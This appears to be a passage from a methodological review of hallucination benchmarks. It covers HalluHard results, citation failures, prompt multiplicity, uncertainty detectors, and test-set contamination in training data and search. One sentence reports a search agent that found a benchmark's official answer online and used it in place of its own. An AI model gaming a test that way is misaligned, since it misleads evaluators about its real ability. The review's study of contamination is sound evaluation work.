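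When scores are this close to a benchmark's limit, the benchmark is of little use for testing other methods. Suppose a model with search scores 95% and can gain only about 2 more points. A new method that removed a quarter of the errors that can still be fixed would raise the score by half a point, which is hard to distinguish from chance even with 4,326 questions.

### Search and reasoning on HalluHard

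HalluHard, the benchmark of multi-turn conversations by Fan and colleagues, leaves models much more room for improvement. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation adds two follow-up questions, for three answers in total.

In the non-coding domains, where the model has to cite its sources, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per domain and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims. An automatic judge with web search then checked each claim against the cited source, even if it was a PDF. Sampling a fixed number of claims stops long answers from counting for more than short ones, but a model could still lower its hallucination rate by making only safe claims.

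For coding, GPT-5-mini classified a whole answer as hallucinated if any installation step, import or function call was made up. The table shows the share of answers counted as hallucinated for coding, and the share of claims for the other domains.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 46.4% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
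| Research questions | 79.4% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 72.7% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 36.8% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| **Average** | **58.8%** | **53.8%** | **38.2%** | **60.0%** | **30.2%** |

The best way to reduce GPT-5.2's hallucinations depends on the domain. On legal cases, reasoning cut the hallucination rate by 13 points and search didn't lower it any further, possibly because many court opinions are in databases that a general web search can't open. On medical guidelines, reasoning made almost no difference and search cut the rate by 25 points. A law firm that relied on the average across domains would expect search to help much more than it did on the legal cases.

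Search also changes which model hallucinates less. In every domain except coding, GPT-5.2 with reasoning hallucinated less than Opus when tested without search, but more when tested with it.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. Claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,500 claims carry less information than 1,500 independent ones. The standard error of a legal score could be from about 1 to 5 percentage points. The 2-point rise for GPT-5.2 with search is therefore inconclusive, as is Opus's 3-point rise in coding. The falls of more than 20 points on research and medical questions are much more reliable.

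The results with search also come from only two model families. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Finding a source and reporting what it says

For research questions, Fan and colleagues distinguished reference failures, where the cited source is invalid (for example, because it doesn't exist), from content failures, where the source doesn't support what the model wrote. Search reduced reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Content failures remained far more common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus.

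The two kinds of hallucination overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. If a claim counts as hallucinated when its reference is unsound or doesn't support it, the published rates can be split into the share of claims with a sound reference and, among those, the share that the reference supports.

| Model | Claims with a sound reference | Of those, claims the reference supports | All claims that pass both checks |
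|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 71.9% | 34% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 93.6% | 51% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.4% | 26% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 93.0% | 76% | 70.4% |

Search helped models cite sound references and report them accurately, but it nearly solved only the first problem. Even if every reference were sound, only about 51% of GPT-5.2's claims would pass both checks, assuming it reported the extra sources no better than the others. That would be a gain of about 3 points from better search alone, while accurately reporting the sources it already finds could add up to 46.

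A Stanford study found that the newest models almost never invent references, according to Губайловский's Russian-language news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. This is progress, but a model can cite a real paper and still get its findings wrong. A benchmark that checks only whether references exist would miss such errors.

Some of the content failures may come from the search tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the tested models couldn't open from search results, so a model might have had to describe a paper from its abstract or from memory. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. They think this likely explains the difference in content failures. If so, Opus's advantage comes partly from easier sources rather than more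 careful reading, and a tool that opens PDFs might narrow the gap.

### Errors in later turns

A single-question benchmark also can't show what happens after a model makes a mistake. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in the three domains with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, and they argue that models build on their own earlier errors.

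But the follow-up questions could explain some of the rise, since they may ask for details that are harder to document. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation. Those conversations typically began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the model's first answer with a correct one and asking the same follow-up.

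### Rarely documented subjects

Benchmark designers often take questions from Wikipedia, so their questions cover subjects that people have written about. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead took subjects from real conversations between users and chatbots for *WildHallucinations*, the benchmark that Becker and colleagues used alongside biographies. About half of its 7,919 subjects had no Wikipedia page. The 15 models that Zhao and colleagues tested hallucinated more on the subjects without one, and adding retrieval reduced hallucinations only slightly.

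These models are old, and the difference may partly come from how the claims were checked. Zhao and colleagues compared the answers with web pages, and a true claim about an obscure subject is less likely to appear on the pages they found. Still, the choice of subjects matters. If a model gets 20% of claims wrong for subjects with a Wikipedia page and 40% for the rest, a Wikipedia-based test will show a 20% error rate, while users who ask about both kinds equally often will see 30%.

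In newer work, Fan and colleagues tested models on a separate set of 350 short questions. Some asked about niche items, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations and works that lesser-known artists had shown in local galleries. Others used the same wording but asked about invented papers and artworks. Models declined the questions about invented items more often and struggled more with the niche ones.

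Their explanation is that niche subjects leave some traces in the training data, while invented ones usually leave none. The traces make the subject seem familiar without giving the model enough information to answer, and a guess has some chance of being right. A developer who tested abstention only on invented subjects, as in one of the HalluLens tasks, could therefore overestimate how well a model recognises what it doesn't know.

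GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on niche subjects, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with it. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after reasoning training therefore doesn't apply to every model.

### Uneven effects across domains

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. It tests answers that models write themselves, unlike most of the original HaluEval. Retrieval and training on human feedback both reduced hallucinations, but more in some domains than in others.

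Retrieval probably helps more in some domains than in others, partly because the kinds of errors differ. It can correct an outdated figure in a finance answer if a current report is online. It helps less with a science question that requires a calculation, because the model may find the right formula and still apply it incorrectly. The average benefit of retrieval across both kinds of question therefore depends on how many of each the dataset's designers included.

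### The same accuracy with different answers

Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates on HalluHard barely changed with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Different claims may still have been wrong each time, since an average can stay the same while individual answers change.

The next table gives an invented example, in which a model answers five questions with two versions of a prompt.

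| Question | Correct answer | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*? | Jack Higgins | Frederick Forsyth | Frederick Forsyth |
| Which vitamin prevents scurvy? | Vitamin C | Vitamin C | Vitamin D |
| Which organ produces insulin? | Pancreas | Liver | Pancreas |
| Which planet has the shortest day? | Jupiter | Saturn | Mercury |
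| **Accuracy** | | **40%** | **40%** |

Three of the five answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 40% because one answer became wrong and another became right. The model answered only one question correctly both times.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. One of their measures, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produced different answers. In the example above, it is 60%.

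The next table gives their results for the largest model in each of six families. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts.

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ambiguity | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% ± 1.3 | 22.9% | 29.0% ± 0.4 | 52.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 20.3% ± 0.9 | 19.6% | 28.2% ± 0.4 | 50.1% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2% ± 1.3 | 18.4% | 28.5% ± 0.6 | 56.4% |
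| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23.4% | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50.0% |

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, accuracy hardly changed, yet five of the six models changed their answers to at least half the questions. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were almost equally accurate, but the Llama 2 model was about twice as likely to change an answer.

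The steady averages are not very surprising, because random changes in individual answers largely cancel out in a large test. If a model guessed at random on 10,000 questions and was right 30% of the time, its accuracy would typically vary by only about half a percentage point between runs.

Ambiguity has a weakness of its own, because it can only rise as researchers try more prompts. A single different answer among many is enough to count. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate self-consistency for each question, which is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. If a share *q*ⱼ of the prompts lead to option *j*, then

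self-consistency = Σ *q*ⱼ²

If nine out of ten prompts lead to one option and the tenth to another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. With a split of eight to two, it is 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8, so they would call the answer stable in the first case and random in the second, although both cases count fully towards ambiguity.

One study sorts answers into consistent facts, consistent errors and randomness. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models gave consistently correct answers to only about 15–20% of the questions, compared with typical accuracies of 25–30%. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, which fits its focus on common misconceptions. Answers on Med-HALT showed far more randomness.

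That contrast may partly reflect how Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompts. They shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT and the worked examples before the question for TruthfulQA. They used paraphrases only for the third main benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR. The figure of over 50% for Med-HALT therefore measures sensitivity to the order of the options, not to rewording. Shuffling the options in both Med-HALT and TruthfulQA would make the comparison fairer.

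The tested models date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones are probably more consistent, though inconsistency hasn't disappeared. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. This test repeats the same question instead of changing the prompt. Small error rates add up over repeated attempts. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each attempt would get all of ten attempts right only about 90% of the time.

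### Consistent errors and hallucination detectors

Consistent and random errors need different remedies. In one Med-HALT question, a pregnant woman has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. When Ganesh and colleagues reordered the options, Llama-3-8B chose different treatments, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, which is wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy. A detector that relies on disagreement among answers could flag the first model's error but not the second's.

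Ganesh and colleagues tested four simple detectors that measure uncertainty in different ways. For each of the 16 models, they compared each detector's average score for correct and incorrect answers, then for consistent and inconsistent ones. The table shows how many of the four detectors had a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.05).

| Benchmark | Correct against incorrect | Consistent against inconsistent |
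|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The paper's conclusion that these detectors detect consistency and not correctness is too strong, because half of the twelve tests for correctness were also significant. Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so the results can't show how useful the detectors would be in practice.

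None of the uncertainty-based detectors separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat the same myth whatever the prompt, but most did on Med-HALT, where models seem to guess more. The mix of consistent and random errors in a benchmark therefore limits how well such a detector can perform on it. A developer who tested only on Med-HALT might wrongly trust the detector to catch common misconceptions.

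### Inconsistent retrieval

Retrieval can correct consistent errors because it brings in information from outside the model. Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval from Wikipedia on two Wikipedia-based benchmarks, Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. The share of consistently correct answers rose, but many questions that models had consistently answered wrongly moved into the random category, and fewer moved the other way.

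A likely explanation is the search method, BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. "Who wrote the novel?" and "Name the book's author" mean the same but share almost no words, so they can lead to different documents and different answers. Consistent with this, the retrieved documents varied more for questions with random answers than for other questions.

This is a correlation, and obscure questions might produce both unstable searches and unstable answers. Ganesh and colleagues also didn't check that their automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some searches may have returned different results because the question had changed. Giving the model the same document for every paraphrase would show how much of the randomness comes from the search. A search method based on meaning might be less sensitive to wording than BM25.

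A change from consistent error to randomness can be an improvement. A model that used to repeat a falsehood every time may now answer correctly for some phrasings, and an uncertainty-based detector has a better chance of flagging the remaining errors. Plain accuracy would reflect the improvement but not the new dependence on wording.

Multiplicity also makes it harder to show that a method "corrected" particular answers. Suppose a new prompt corrects 15 of 100 answers and spoils 12. If a harmless rewording corrects 13 and spoils 13, most of the new prompt's 15 corrections would probably have happened without it. A harmless rewording can therefore serve as a sham method in tests of prompts and retrieval, as forced "yes" answers do in tests of visual contrastive decoding.

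### Narrow benchmarks

These differences between domains are a reason to test a method on the kind of question it will be used for. A hospital learns more from results on medical questions than from an average that includes trivia and code. Specialists can also judge which errors are dangerous, such as recommending tetracycline to a pregnant patient, whereas in a general score that error has the same weight as a wrong date.

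A narrow benchmark can also use a scoring rule that suits its subject. In coding, a model may define a function and call it a few lines later. A checker that searched the web for only the call would find nothing and count a correct line as a hallucination, so Fan and colleagues had the judge read the whole coding answer.

However, HalluHard's scores don't all measure the same thing. In the coding part, one invented function call makes the entire answer count as hallucinated, while the other parts count individual claims. If a typical coding answer contained ten calls with independent errors, GPT-5.2's rate of 15.8% with search would mean that only about 1.7% of its calls were wrong. Comparing either number with its 35.6% on legal claims would be misleading. HalluHard's overall average gives equal weight to three rates for claims and one for whole answers, so an average of 30.2% is neither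 the share of claims nor the share of answers that were hallucinated.

Tests limited to one domain tend to be small, which makes modest improvements hard to detect, and a developer with many of them can report only the most favorable ones. Researchers can keep most of the benefit of such tests by running the same models with and without the method under study in every domain and publishing each result separately. Comparisons within a domain then remain valid, even though hallucination rates in law and coding mean different things.

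## Test questions that leak into training data and search results

Comparing a model with and without a mitigation method is fair only if neither version already knows the test answers. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021 and SimpleQA since 2024, so models have had several ways to meet them:

- The training data may contain exact copies of the test items.
- The training data may contain paraphrases, translations or discussions of the items.
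- A model with a search tool may find a page with the answers during the test.

Researchers call all three contamination. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for the first two. It calculates the share of a benchmark's information that also appears in the training data, including paraphrases.

### How a leak changes a measured gain

Accuracy is an average over questions. If a share *c* of the items has leaked, then

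measured gain = (1 − *c*) × gain on clean items + *c* × gain on leaked items

The table gives two invented cases. In the first, the method works, and both versions of the model have memorised 40% of the test. In the second, the method does nothing, but the treated version has seen 10% of the test while the untreated version has seen none of it.

| Questions | Both versions saw 40%: before → after | Only the treated version saw 10%: before → after |
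|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% → 60% | 50% → 50% |
| Leaked | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| **All** | **70% → 76%** | **50% → 55%** |

The two methods look about equally good on the whole test, with gains of 6 and 5 points, but on the clean questions the first gains 10 points and the second gains none. The relative fall in errors is still correct for the first method, because errors drop by a fifth both on the whole test (from 30% to 24%) and on the clean questions (from 50% to 40%). The two match only if the model makes no errors on the questions whose answers it has memorised.

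The second case can arise when a developer fine-tunes a model on web data and compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Training openly on part of TruthfulQA and testing on the rest is different, because no test item leaks.

### Planting TruthfulQA in the training data

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) deliberately leaked test questions by fine-tuning three open models on a general instruction dataset mixed with some TruthfulQA items, each repeated one, three or five times. A comparison version of each model was trained on the same number of examples, with no test items.

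They also tried to correct the inflated scores by making small changes to the embeddings, the numbers that represent a question's words inside the model. Their method learns changes that bring the model's output closer to that of a reference model, here the same model before fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the leaked items.

| Model | Exposures | No leak | With leak | After correction | Share of the rise removed |
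|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1 | 28.7% | 89.0% | 36.6% | 87% |
| Mistral | 3 | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 64% |
| Mistral | 5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 59.5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 55.5% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 55.5% | 100% | 79.0% | 47% |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 47.4% | 90.0% | 51.7% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% | 88% |
| Llama 3 | 5 | 47.4% | 99.5% | 66.0% | 64% |

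A single exposure added 31 to 60 points, but memorised answers can't explain most of that gain, because accuracy also rose on TruthfulQA questions that were never in the training data. It went from 26.9% to 86.5% for Mistral, from 57.2% to 78.4% for Qwen and from 45.2% to 88.5% for Llama. The models may have learned the benchmark's standard of truth, or surface cues, which training can teach without any leak. On MMLU, by contrast, three exposures raised scores by 24 to 44 points on the leaked questions and by only 7 to 12 on the others.

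Leaking some TruthfulQA items can therefore inflate the "clean" part of the gain formula too. A researcher who checked for leaks by comparing scores on leaked and unleaked items would find little difference and might wrongly conclude that leaks had not affected the scores.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an accidental leak. A copy of TruthfulQA in pretraining data would be a tiny fraction of the text, but here the items were in a much smaller fine-tuning set.

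In mitigation research, the correction would probably also cancel some of a real improvement in truthfulness, because it pulls the model back towards its earlier version. Chai and colleagues checked for side effects on a benchmark they hadn't leaked, where accuracy changed by 1 to 4 points. They didn't test the correction on a model that an ordinary method had made more truthful.

### Looking for leaks in training data

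Developers with access to the training data can search it for test items. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) describes several rules for deciding what counts as a match. GPT-3's developers flagged an item if it shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the training data. Google flagged an item for its PaLM model if at least 70% of the item's eight-word runs appeared in the training data. GPT-4's developers looked for a match of at least 50 characters.

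Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so Li and colleagues searched the web for each question with its answer and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They found between 1.1% and 45.8% of the items, depending on the benchmark. A model trained on the archive still may not have seen these items, because developers filter it before training. Accuracy was up to 14% higher on the items found in one benchmark, but there was very little difference on MMLU.

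Text matching misses most rewordings. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on the leaked benchmarks after training on paraphrased and translated test items that the standard checks had missed. Forum discussions and synthetic training data can leak answers in the same way.

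Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose an audit for such indirect leaks. Several copies of a model each delete parts of a question, reword it and add irrelevant text, and another copy answers from the combined results. In the control condition, one copy passes the question on as completely as it can. If the garbled versions lead to better answers than the control, they suspect that fragments of the question have triggered a memory of it. But several rewrites together may simply preserve a detail that the single control copy lost, and with only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance.

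Other tests look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour:

| Test | Sign of exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob | The model finds even the least predictable words of an item fairly likely | Needs a threshold, which may come from a different kind of text |
| Order test | The model finds the dataset more probable in its published order than when shuffled | Misses copies in another order |
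| TS-Guessing | The model can reconstruct a wrong answer option that the researcher has hidden | Some options are easy to guess |

The reasoning behind TS-Guessing, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), is that a model that has never seen a question has no good basis for reproducing the exact wording of a wrong option. But in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), models guessed a small share of the hidden options even for newly created questions, possibly because the other options followed a pattern.

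A fall in accuracy on questions newer than a model's training data is another common but unreliable sign of leakage. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions from the same material can show very different patterns of accuracy over time.

### Have models seen TruthfulQA?

The direct evidence of leakage is weak. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran all three behavioural tests on 14 open models and flagged only two models for TruthfulQA, each on one test.

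The order test flagged OLMo-7B, with a p-value of 0.044 against a cutoff of 0.05. If none of the models had seen the benchmark and the 14 tests were independent, there would still be about a 51% chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The results as a group are more suggestive of exposure to the benchmark, because 12 of the 14 p-values were below 0.5, when about seven would be expected by chance. But models that had never seen the benchmark might also assign a higher probability to the published order, because neighbouring questions share a topic.

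TS-Guessing flagged gemma-7b, whose guesses had a word-overlap score of 0.44, above the cutoff of 0.4. But the test is poorly suited to TruthfulQA because the false options are often versions of the same myth, so a model can infer one from the others. Consistent with this, nine of the 14 models scored higher on TruthfulQA than on either of the other two benchmarks tested this way.

Other claims about contamination may rest on similar evidence. Roig states that TruthfulQA shows evidence of contamination, citing a source also used for the finding that models guessed 52–57% of hidden options on MMLU, so the source appears to be the paper by Deng and colleagues that introduced TS-Guessing. If so, the claim about TruthfulQA has the same weakness.

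Many models have probably been trained on at least parts of TruthfulQA, because it has been online for so long. The three tests don't establish this for any particular model, but they don't rule it out either, because all of them can miss leaks.

### Finding the answers during the test

A search tool can leak test answers to a model that never saw them in training. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on public benchmarks and checked the agents' logs for copies of those benchmarks on Hugging Face, a dataset-hosting site. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and used that instead.

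On SimpleQA, the agents retrieved a leaked copy for 43 to 52 of the 4,326 questions, or 1.0–1.2%. The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 3%, which fits Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, better than SimpleQA. Two of the agents answered every leaked SimpleQA question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The third agent scored only 1.3 points higher on the leaked questions.

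A search leak resembles the second case in the table, because a baseline without search can't find the leaked answers. Here, though, *c* is tiny, so a 7-point advantage on 1.2% of the questions adds less than 0.1 points to the overall score. Even if an agent would otherwise have missed every leaked question, the leak would add only 1.2 points. Search more than doubled one agent's accuracy on SimpleQA, so copies on Hugging Face explain almost none of that gain.

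Leaked questions might also be easier than the others. To check, Han and colleagues blocked access to Hugging Face and reran the affected questions from all the benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is better evidence that the copies had helped.

Their count is a minimum for these agents because it leaves out copies on other sites, such as GitHub and personal blogs. It also doesn't apply to every search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face.

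*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses a broader classification with three categories: search results that reveal only the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that give context about the question, and pages that state the answer. Checking the content of every retrieved page this way could catch leaks on sites that nobody thought to block.

Another safeguard is to allow only pages from before the benchmark's release. When Han and colleagues did this, SimpleQA scores fell but stayed well above those without search. The fall could come from removing leaked answers or useful newer pages. Date filters also let some newer information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions, where the model should see nothing from after a cutoff date. Google's filter let through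 a page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions, and DuckDuckGo's for 55%. Those rates don't apply to SimpleQA, where an ordinary page that contains the answer is a legitimate source.

### Removing or rewriting leaked questions

The simplest remedy is to drop the items that a detector flags. Chai and colleagues show how missed items keep the score too high. Suppose half of a test has leaked, and a model gets 50% of the clean items and 90% of the leaked ones right. Its score is 70%. A detector that misses 14% of the leaked items and wrongly removes 10% of the clean ones leaves

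(0.5 × 0.9 × 50% + 0.5 × 0.14 × 90%) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 55.4%

Filtering removes most of the inflation, but the remaining 5.4 points are as large as many reported gains. If only a tenth of the test had leaked, the filtered score would be 50.7%. The filtered test is also a different set of questions, so its scores aren't comparable with older ones.

Rewriting the questions keeps every item in the benchmark. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting and measured the fidelity and resistance of each. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a model not trained on the benchmark gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model's result stays the same after it is trained on the original benchmark. Fidelity can be low even if accuracy stays the same, because the model may get different questions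 right.

| TruthfulQA version | Fidelity | Resistance after mild leak | Resistance after intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.794 | 0.687 |
| With typing errors | 0.917 | 0.792 | 0.693 |
| Options in a new order | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.699 |
| Six changes combined | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.725 |

Small changes to the questions offered almost no protection, and the combined changes offered a little but greatly reduced fidelity. Some of that loss is just the usual sensitivity to prompts, since reordering the options already changes 15% of the results. But rewriting a question can also make its stored answer wrong, as happened when "At what age can you vote?" became a question about the United States.

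### Fresh questions, invented documents and private tests

Using new questions avoids leaked copies of old ones. HalluLens, for example, can generate them from Wikipedia pages. The tested model may have read the pages, but it shouldn't have seen the questions. However, each new batch can contain new mistakes in the questions or reference answers.

RIKER, Roig's benchmark, goes further by using invented facts. A program fills a database with fictional people, companies and contracts, and uses templates to turn the records into documents such as leases. It can generate a question about the total rent one landlord receives in a given month and calculate the right answer from the database, so no person or LLM judge has to label anything. A new random seed produces a new set of documents.

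This largely prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it tests only whether the model reports the supplied documents accurately, not whether it can answer questions about the world correctly. Roig argues that a model's failure on RIKER predicts failure on real documents, although success doesn't guarantee that it will do well on them. The prediction about failure may not hold, because artificial documents could be harder to read than real ones. A model trained on earlier RIKER documents might also learn where the templates place each kind of fact, much as Chai and colleagues' models improved on TruthfulQA questions they had never seen.

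A private test set keeps the questions off the web, but the tester still has to send them to the model. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that the questions can leak this way if a company's terms allow it to train on what users submit. Outsiders also can't check a private set for wrong labels or surface cues.

### Separating leakage from difficulty

When a model scores lower on a new test than on the old one, leakage is only one possible reason, because the new questions may simply be harder. One way to separate the two is to test an older model whose training ended before the original benchmark came out. In this invented example, both models take both tests:

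| Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, may have seen the old test | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Older model, can't have seen it | 60% | 52% | 8 points |

If the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models, 8 points of the newer model's drop come from difficulty and 7 from leakage. That assumption may be wrong, since a weaker model can lose more or fewer points than a stronger one on the same harder questions.

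A new test set can also hide a leak if it is easier than the old one. SimpleQA screened out easy questions, so a model could score just as high on a replacement that didn't, even without its memorised answers. The older model in the comparison also shouldn't be one used to select the old test's questions, because that selection lowers its score on the old test.

Difficulty matters less when researchers test a model with and without a mitigation method on the same new questions. But easier questions can still shrink the measured gain, even if neither the old nor the new questions have leaked.
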